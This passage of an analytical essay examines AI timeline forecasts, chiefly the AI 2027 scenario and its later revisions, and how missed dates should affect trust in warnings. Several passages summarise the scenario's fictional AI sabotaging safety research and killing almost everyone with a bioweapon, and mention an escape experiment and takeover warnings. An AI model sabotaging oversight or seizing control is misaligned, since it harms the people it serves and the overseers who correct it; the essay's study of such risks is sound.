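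Early and late misses together suggest that forecasters are poor at judging which tasks are hard for machines. They expected general intelligence and housework too soon, and mathematics and programming too late. Widening the range of dates in both directions is therefore sounder than pushing every new date back, which would have made the errors on the mathematics benchmarks worse. Readers can't learn this from lists of missed deadlines, because a forecaster who says "never" or "hundreds of years" has no deadline to miss. In Shakirov's review, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that it may take hundreds of years, or thousands, before some AI turns evil. That forecast won't expire in anyone's lifetime, but a single early counterexample could refute it.

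## What happened to the AI 2027 forecast?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the next famous AI forecast to come due. Its scenario describes, month by month, how AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Eli Lifland held first place on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at the think tank RAND, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario, collected comments from more than 100 people before publishing it on April 3, 2025. In its introduction, *AI 2027* says such a forecast is impossible to make and compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

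Lifland summarized the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, AI has made a fictional company's software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 it can do nearly all the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. Each version of the AI then builds a better successor, until it far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company continues at full speed, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down for a few months, which is just long enough to prevent the catastrophe.

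So 2027 is the date of a technical milestone. The catastrophe comes three years later, in only one of the two endings.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had barely begun to train it on those. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction "(and because it would be annoying to change)." He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario," meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving that quickly.

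### How a forecast can have two dates

The most likely year and the 50 percent date are often years apart in forecasts like this one, because AI cannot arrive in the past but might arrive very late. Here is an invented forecast with that shape:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
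| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2029. A reporter who heard 2027 in one interview and 2029 in another might announce a two-year delay, even though the forecast had not changed.

### The verdict of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent much of the year raising expectations. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, wrote that Altman was confident in January that he knew how to build AGI, but by August no longer found the term useful. GPT-5 got record benchmark scores, but it had bugs, and OpenAI briefly cut off access to its older models. Many users thought it was a step backward.

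On August 9, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He meant predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which one company's AI improves itself and leaves every rival behind. He argued that the opposite was happening, because the leading models performed about equally well, kept overtaking one another and were starting to specialize. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong."

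Sacks described the market well, but his evidence is of little use in judging *AI 2027*. The takeoff it forecast was still well over a year away, and it placed the other companies only three to nine months behind the leader, close enough for the lead to change hands. For mid-2025, it predicted AI agents that were impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Sacks also acknowledged that the situation "could change," a qualification Krishnan did not make. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blamed much of the confusion on OpenAI for giving a momentous name to a modest release while AI in general kept improving fast.

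The two advisers were right about the direction, though. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, described how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025 and sentiment reversed in the second half of the year. Kokotajlo's own median moved to the end of 2029 that August. Most of the 20 people interviewed for an *MIT Technology Review* article, excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, said their timelines had lengthened slightly. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the advisers' posts were "deranged and/or dishonest," which is harsh given that he had just moved his own date in the same direction. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for worrying "isn't about imminence." That describes Russell's own argument fairly, but it fits *AI 2027* less well because the scenario has a near-term date in its title.

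### The headlines of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates. *The Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom," in an article that the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), from the business magazine *Inc.*, opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." He had not predicted that. The magazine had attached the catastrophe to a date forecast for a different event, as people did when they retold the 1989 UN story.

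The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027. It also objected that several exaggerated the delay by comparing the old modal year with a new median or with the new model's output. The project's website displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and reporters mistook these for Kokotajlo's, although the website identified them as Lifland's.

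The authors accepted part of the blame. They wrote that the comparison was "tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They had not added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was the modal year until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication.

A like-for-like comparison still shows a delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland said on AXRP that the most likely year moved less, to around 2028 or 2029. The headline "AI expert delays timeline" was true, although the numbers under it were muddled. But readers could not have guessed from it that both men's forecasts had moved earlier over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had dropped to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was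 2060 in 2021.

### Was the title worth it?

Lifland told AXRP that the attention the scenario received was at roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected. More people fixed on the date than the authors had anticipated, and he thought the name was one reason. Some readers took 2027 literally, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many people came to believe that AGI might arrive soon, which was the goal.

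Nobody can tell how much of the attention came from the title. Lifland also credits much of it to Alexander's rewriting, and a vivid story in which everybody dies might have spread under any name. The misreadings are easier to trace to the title. By choosing it, AI 2027's authors put themselves in the odd position of agreeing with a critic about the date. The critic, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, thought they were "way off" and pictured gloating about it at Christmas 2027. One of them replied that if the objection was that timelines were longer than 2027, "we actually all agree on that."

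The authors put a year in the title to make the forecast concrete and give people a reason to check it. They could have had both benefits and still printed "our 50 percent dates run from 2028 into the 2030s" directly below the title on the first day. They would have lost very little attention, and they could have pointed to that line in January 2028. Leaving it out created a risk for everyone who warns about AI, because a missed 2027 would hurt the credibility of people who never endorsed the date. Helen Toner and David Krueger have feared this effect from short timelines in general.

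### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* included many numbers so that people could check its predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent.

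At 65 percent of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power to slow, which pushed the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave a less favorable result than the 75 percent from averaging the predictions individually. For coding ability, they chose a more favorable comparison and reported that progress was on pace with the curve they had meant to publish. The graph they published contained an error, and progress was at only 66 percent of the pace it showed. The coding forecast should be scored against the published graph because that is the one readers saw.

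The newsletter Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection. The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on the authors' own estimate that speed-up was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-center construction were raising the average. One of the authors replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is decent evidence that AI had become useful, but it doesn't show that AI was accelerating research. Lifland and Kokotajlo said most of the shortfall came from overestimating the speed-up at the start of the scenario. That explains the error, but it also means the speed-up had further to go.

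By July 2026 the authors had raised the grade to about 75 percent, and in August they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

### Dates that moved and milestones that changed

The group's forecasts since January 2026 refer to several different milestones, so a reader who mixes them up will misjudge whether the group has changed its mind.

- An *Automated Coder* is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
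- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group means this when it says AGI.
- *Superintelligence* is further above the best human than the best human is above the median one, by a factor of two.

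| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
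| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2025 Lifland forecast a "superhuman coder" for 2030. By January 2026 he was forecasting the Automated Coder, which he considers a lower bar, for 2032. Because the milestones differ, his forecast moved later by more than the two years between those dates.

In April, the AI Futures Project began moving its forecast dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied on estimates of time horizons by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest coding task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete at least half the time. Time horizons were growing faster than the AI Futures Project had assumed, and Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

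He also changed his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take a human three years, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. This change was his judgment, not something METR had measured. Going from one-year to three-year tasks takes about 1.6 doublings in task length, so on a steady trend the change alone brought the date forward by roughly six months.

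In August the group added a second method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They estimated how much faster AI makes a company's programmers, then assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up of an Automated Coder at 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The current speed-up is the weakest of these numbers. Anthropic's staff had put their own at about 4x in a survey, while METR had measured 1.04x to 1.2x in a study and considered that too low.

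The ranges in that update deserve more attention than the medians. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and the same chance of arriving after October 2070.

### November 2026

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after its staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible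 for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all." All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Kokotajlo had also given 2027 in August, but for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. He had since brought his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about a year, and Lifland had moved his much further.

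METR's report was the biggest reason. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that had been furthest behind. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

The forecasters were honest to publish that number. They mostly asked what was wrong with their model, but the measurement is uncertain and the model gave such a result very little probability, so the measurement may be off too. Their 1.7 fits a simple calculation in which AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). With 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, in place of 2, the same calculation gives about 1.2, which would be far less startling. The forecasters also tried other methods,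 most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of these extrapolate from Anthropic's own graphs or its employees' opinions, so they are not fully independent.

### Replies to the November post

Before the post, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its report, had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's finding was more significant than it sounds. Better models come from both better software and more computing power, so doubling overall progress means speeding up software research by perhaps two to three times. Software research in turn requires both researchers' labor and computers to run experiments. If labor and computing matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimated about ten times, and Anthropic's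 employees informally reported twelve.

The sharpest dissent came from Tadepalli (2026), who had first endorsed METR's findings. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* argued that the report concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether that automation leads quickly to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt this second step, since AI might need data about the rest of the world that it can't get by doing AI research. Tadepalli also suspected that more computing power for experiments explained much of the acceleration. If so, METR's figures of 80 percent and 1.7 are both too high.

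Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also wondered why anyone had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He relayed a new dated warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

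The forecasters pushed their dates back in 2025 and pulled them forward three times in 2026, the last time largely because of one report. Changing direction is not a fault in itself, since a forecaster who always revised in the same direction should have anticipated the revisions. The size of the last change is more worrying. If eleven weeks of research at one company can move a careful forecaster's median by years, the earlier medians rested on very little evidence, and the present one may too.

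### What the end of 2027 will settle

If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecast of April 2025 will not have failed in any strong sense, because none of its authors had put the chance of AGI by then as high as 50%. A miss would count more against the November forecast. Its authors consider a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 more likely than not, so this time they can't answer a miss by pointing to a later median. But the forecast is conditional, and a serious industry-wide pause, which the same post calls for, would leave it untested.

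Even without a pause, the forecast may be difficult to score. The milestone depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and outsiders will know that only if the company tells them. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI should be easier to recognize, because it could do any office job. Whether such an AI would then turn against people is a separate question that may not be settled in 2027, and the first such deaths in the story occur in 2030.

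## How much should a missed date lower confidence in a warning?

The loss of confidence should depend mostly on how probable the warner said the harm was. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, someone who gave it a 20% chance has lost very little credibility, and someone who was nearly certain has lost almost all of it. The size of the loss can be calculated with Bayes' rule, a method for revising beliefs. You start with how much you believe each of two rival views, multiply each figure by the probability of the actual outcome under that view, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

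Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and a doubter gives it 2%. A reader can't tell which of them understands the subject better, so the reader gives each estimate a 50% chance of being the right one. 2030 then ends without the disaster, an outcome the forecaster had given an 80% chance and the doubter 98%.

- Forecaster: 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40
- Doubter: 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49
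- New belief in the forecaster: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.49) = 0.449, or about 45%

If the forecaster had said 95%, the first line would be 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, and belief in the forecaster would fall to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.49), or about 5%. Here are the results for several levels of confidence, always against a doubter who says 2%:

| Forecaster's stated chance | Belief in the forecaster if nothing happens | Belief in the forecaster if the disaster happens |
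|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 75% | 20% | 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 98% |

Exaggerating confidence hurts a forecaster more than it helps. A forecaster who says 95% instead of 20% gains seven points of belief if the disaster comes and loses forty if it doesn't. One miss at 95% lowers belief about as much as fifteen consecutive misses at 20%. Al Gore's claim of a 75% chance of an ice-free Arctic belongs in the third row of the table.

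Hubinger's forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within about ten years would lose little credibility if humanity survived. A reader who started out split evenly between him and a doubter who says 1% would lower their confidence in him from 50% to 48%. Mueller was therefore right that survival can't discredit such a forecast, since the forecast itself makes survival nine times as likely as extinction. People can test 10% forecasts only across many events. If someone gives 10% to each of a hundred smaller events, about ten of them should happen.

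### What quiet years do to a risk

If a predicted harm hasn't happened after several years, it can be less likely to happen at all but more likely to happen in the next year. Suppose a harm has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, spread evenly at 2.5 percentage points a year. If five years pass without it, 12.5 points are ruled out. That leaves 37.5 points for the other fifteen years and 50 for the possibility that it doesn't happen within the 20 years. The chance that it happens in the remaining fifteen years is therefore 37.5 ÷ 87.5, or about 43%, down from 50%. The chance that it happens in the next year is 2.5 ÷ 87.5, or about 2.9%, up from 2.5%.

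| Quiet years so far | Chance in the rest of the 20 years | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives an everyday example. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to one in three, by the formula derived in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to the same one in three. The paper also describes a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist rightly thought a call was less and less likely. He was also right to be increasingly nervous about putting another bottle of fruit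 flies to sleep, because they would wake up and fly away if the phone interrupted him.

A skeptic and a warner can likewise both learn something true from the same five years, but the warner can't keep giving a 50% chance for the original period without new evidence.

The even spread and the 20-year limit are both assumptions. If someone claims that a disaster has a 2.5% chance every year forever, years without one don't change the figure for next year, but they slowly weaken the claim. If the only alternative is zero risk, confidence in the claim falls from 50% to about 38% after twenty such years. And if the harm depends on what AI can do, the risk should be tracked by AI progress rather than by years. If AI progresses at 65% of the expected pace, as the *AI 2027* team once estimated, five years use up only a little over three years' worth of the risk, which leaves a chance of about 46%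 over a longer period.

### The argument about false alarms

Scott Alexander published two posts in 2024 against dismissing AI warnings because of old false alarms. He is not a neutral party, since he later helped write *AI 2027*. One post on Astral Codex Ten criticized people who cite past panics over coffee, overpopulation or global cooling to argue that fears about AI are groundless. One unnecessary panic, he wrote, proves only that unnecessary panics exist, which everybody already knew. To draw a useful rule of thumb from it, a skeptic would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He doubted that anyone had done this. An example is also weak evidence if the person offering it went looking for it. If somebody sets out to collect facts that favor Russia in its war with Ukraine, learning from them that Russia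 has good tanks should barely change anyone's mind.

Alexander then found the same fault in an argument he had liked. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Alexander admitted that this is the coffee argument in reverse, because one mistaken claim that something is impossible shows very little about superintelligence.

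This answers a skeptic who cites a single failed prediction, but not one who uses fifty years of examples to choose a starting probability. Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and the 50% in the first example was arbitrary. Starting at 10% because such warnings usually fail is legitimate if the examples are a fair sample. Rode and Fischbeck's count of expired forecasts has faults, but it is a better basis for that choice than any list of glaring failures.

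Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses warnings repeated by the same people, using the example of a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor says that nobody knows if it's safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, saw the same mistake in critics of a California bill on AI safety testing. They complained that safety advocates had worried about AI models of one size, then models 10 times as large, then 100 times as large, with no disaster so far.

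He also gave an example in which one theory puts the chance that each new Western weapon sent to Ukraine will provoke a Russian nuclear attack at 2%, and another puts it at zero. If confidence in each theory starts at 50%, three weapons without an attack should lower confidence in the first only to 48.5%. More deliveries without an attack would eventually discredit it, but by the same arithmetic it would take about 146 in total to lower confidence to 5%.

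Alexander limited his own argument with an invented character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. A drug must become toxic at some dose, but nothing guarantees that a party will eventually abolish elections. Penny should therefore lose trust each time her warning fails, slowly if she says 2% and quickly if she says 98%. In his example, a listener who thinks the danger is negligible hears Penny say 90% and settles on 45%, halfway between their estimates. After three normal terms, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%.

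The two sides disagree about whether an AI warner resembles the doctor or Penny, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that several of Alexander's examples assume the answer. Another asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. The best replies agreed that misses should count against even an "inevitable" event. Someone who is 99% sure of an event, and thinks it equally likely on each of the next thousand days, should be down to 50% after 990 quiet days. For human deaths, we can use mortality tables to judge when the wait has become too long. It would have been remarkable for Fidel Castro to reach 110, and if he had reached 150, there would have been reason to reconsider whether he was mortal. No such table exists for AI, and people disagree about whether to measure its equivalent of the drug dose in years, computing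 power or training data.

Alexander set a modest threshold: he thought it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. AI had broken into real companies' systems by the summer of 2026, so the skeptics who laughed at the early doses were wrong to treat that harm as imaginary. But going from AI that can hack a company to AI that kills everyone is a large step, and the drug analogy doesn't support it, because a powerful AI isn't by definition a lethal dose.

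### Looking for the wolf

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at an event that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. A venture capitalist at the same event said that people once thought trains and electricity were the end of the world. Soon afterward, in early 2025, a writer who takes extinction by AI seriously looked for the failed warnings.

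The writer found nobody credible who expected trains or electric wires to wipe out humanity, although Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear the overhead wires that had electrocuted a repairman in public. Some people did think that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists investigated and rejected that idea, whereas many AI researchers are themselves raising the alarm about AI.

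The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the replies qualified. Several cited proposals to regulate models of a size that later proved harmless, but proposing a rule in case something goes wrong is different from predicting that it will. Mowshowitz compared such proposals to asking for a boy to watch the sheep, rather than crying wolf. Another reply cited OpenAI's decision to delay its model GPT-2, which concerned misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

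The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer, who admitted both problems. The writer also said that Yudkowsky had repeatedly refused to give dates, which overlooks Yudkowsky's 2017 bet that AI would end the world by 2030. And because the request was for specific predictions, vague warnings could not count as failures. If warners rarely miss dates because they rarely give them, skeptics can complain about the lack of dates instead, and that complaint is at least as strong.

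Some readers thought the post too lenient toward its own side. A researcher objected that a popular account had shared an experiment in a way that implied a model had tried to escape in the real world, though another reader found the account's summary fair. Others thought the advice to stress uncertainty was politically unwise, because governments don't act urgently on hedged statements. One of them put the chance of doom from superhuman AI at about 90% and was willing to let his reputation suffer if he was wrong. It should suffer heavily in that case. If superhuman AI arrives and people survive, a reader who had been equally confident in his estimate and a doubter's estimate of 2% should lower their confidence in his from 50% to about 9%.

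The writer did give skeptics a deadline, which they seldom get. The writer said it will be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most.

### Whose miss is it?

Most people who warn about AI did not choose the dates that other warners missed. Whether those misses should lower their credibility depends on how likely their shared theory made the predicted event by those dates. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 95% chance of happening by 2027, while the general theory that advanced AI is dangerous gives it only 10%. If 2027 passes without the event, confidence in the forecaster, measured against the usual doubter, falls from 50% to 5%, while confidence in the theory falls from 50% to 48%.

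We can easily calculate how much a missed date should lower confidence in a warning only if somebody has worked out what the theory behind it implies. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) ask when a failed test should count against a theory and when it should count only against the theorist. In mathematical fields, they write, anyone can see a theorist adding a fudge factor to absorb an awkward fact. In psychology, theories are stated in ordinary language, which leaves their supporters plenty of room to decide afterwards what was a fair test. The same is true of theories about AI takeover. Tetlock and colleagues want rival camps to agree before the results come in on how much each possible result would change their confidence.

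Where nobody has done that, a decent substitute is to check who objected to the date before it passed. Schmidt criticized the early dates for an ice-free Arctic before they passed, so their failure shouldn't count against him. A campaigner who repeated a frightening date while it was useful and disowned it afterwards should lose a good deal of credibility.

Counting misses separately can also exaggerate their weight as evidence. Gore took his Arctic date from Maslowski, and Wadhams reached his own by a similar method. If three forecasters independently gave their predictions a 75% chance and all missed, confidence in their shared approach would fall from 50% to under 2%. If two of them were repeating the third, it should fall only to 20%, as it would after a single miss. The right figure for the Arctic forecasts lies somewhere in between.

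Forecasts based on the same evidence should count for less both when they agree and when they fail. If ten forecasters moved their dates to 2027 after reading the same METR report, their agreement today is closer to one opinion than to ten, and a miss will be closer to one failure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed looking at whether the number of people giving a warning is growing. It is a bad sign if one person predicts something three times, but if one person predicts it, then two, then ten, the event may be getting close. The growth may also mean that the idea has become fashionable, so the newcomers count for more if they had their own reasons.

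The failed predictions about famine, oil and ice on the skeptics' lists are fairly independent of one another, so each is separate evidence of the general taste for alarm that Mueller describes.

### What survivors can learn

If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it. Any list of past extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. People who issue such warnings sometimes conclude that humanity's survival so far is no evidence at all about the size of the risk.

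According to a related idea, the anthropic shadow, disasters that kill all observers look rarer in the historical record than they are, because nobody is left to record them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that people therefore tend to underestimate catastrophic risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas works with a similar model but rejects this conclusion. In that model, each generation faces some chance of a supervolcano, and life has some chance of surviving each eruption.

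A hypothetical example shows why. Of 100 violent planets, each has a 50% chance of an eruption, and life survives an eruption one time in ten. Fifty planets have no eruption, and life survives on five of the other fifty. Only five of the 55 planets with surviving observers, or 9%, have an eruption in their history, although half of all the planets had one. The shadow is real in that eruptions are underrepresented in the histories survivors can observe.

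If there are also 100 calm planets, each with a 1% chance of an eruption, 99 of them should have none. Survivors who find no eruption in their past, and don't know which kind of planet they live on, are on one of 50 violent planets or 99 calm ones, so they should think there is about a one-in-three chance that theirs is violent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without considering the anthropic shadow, because 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.99) is about a third. Survivors see a biased history, but they are also more likely to be somewhere safe, and the two effects cancel. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that, in practice, people should use the plain estimate from the historical record. Philosophers still argue about how to reason from one's own existence, but the claim that people can learn nothing from having survived looks wrong.

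Humanity's survival so far may not tell us much about whether extinction warnings were right. If a forecaster in each of ten successive decades gave extinction a 10% chance in that decade, and all ten were right about the odds, humanity would still have a 35% chance of surviving all ten decades. Survival is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of 90% but weak evidence against forecasts of 10%. The years before anyone built powerful AI also don't test what powerful AI will do, however many there were.

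The problem of missing witnesses doesn't excuse the missed dates of most warnings on the skeptics' lists, because billions of people would have been left to confirm famine, drowned islands or an ice-free Arctic. Even when a warning is about extinction, people can look for near misses and smaller accidents of the same kind. If AI that escapes human control is a serious danger, escapes that do limited damage should become more common first. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about that than any number of quiet decades.

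### When people prevent the harm

Suppose a warner gives a disaster an 80% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, while a doubter gives it a 2% chance either way. If people act and the disaster doesn't happen, a reader who was 50% confident in the warner should now be 49% confident. The outcome is very little evidence that the warning was a false alarm or that it prevented a disaster, so the reader needs other evidence to judge who was right.

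Plenty of evidence supported the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, which was worse than anyone had predicted. Aircraft then flew into the hole and measured ozone falling where reactive chlorine rose. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, production of the chemicals collapsed, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. A NASA-led team later simulated a world without controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Nobody can observe that outcome, but the warning deserves full credit because the chemistry in the simulation had already passed real-world tests.

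The year-2000 computer bug is a less clear case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. They worked on the problem for over a decade, governments and companies spent enormous sums, and the UN set up a center to coordinate repairs. Russia and the United States cooperated to keep a glitch in either country's early-warning system from starting a nuclear war. So little went wrong on January 1, 2000 that many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

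The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, England, it made a hospital computer get the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results for the risk of Down's syndrome. But skeptics can fairly point out that Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and Britain did and also had few serious problems. Italy and South Korea depended less on old software and got some of the repairs from foreign suppliers, which is part of the explanation but probably not all of it. Some of the money spent on preparation surely went on faults that people could have fixed cheaply when they appeared.

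The Y2K warning that software would fail unless someone repaired it was sound. The forecasts of planes falling from the sky were poor, especially by late 1999, when governments were fairly confident that the important repairs were done. People who issue a conditional warning should revise it when the condition changes.

Prevention can excuse a missed date only if people did roughly what the warner asked, early enough and on a large enough scale. The claim is much stronger if places that did less fared worse, or if the first stages of the harm had already appeared. By that standard, Tolba could claim prevention for the ozone layer but not for the rest of his 1982 warning.

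### "Off on timing"

The skeptics' best reply is that all this care over probabilities gives warners too many excuses. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent almost 20 years collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He found that experts whose predictions failed used a few standard excuses, such as that the event almost happened, or that they were merely "off on timing" and it would happen eventually. Tetlock and colleagues add that vague wording also protects forecasters, because people may take "might happen" to mean anything from 10% to 90%. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a third excuse that fits both climate and AI especially well, which is that the forecast was wrong but in the safe direction.

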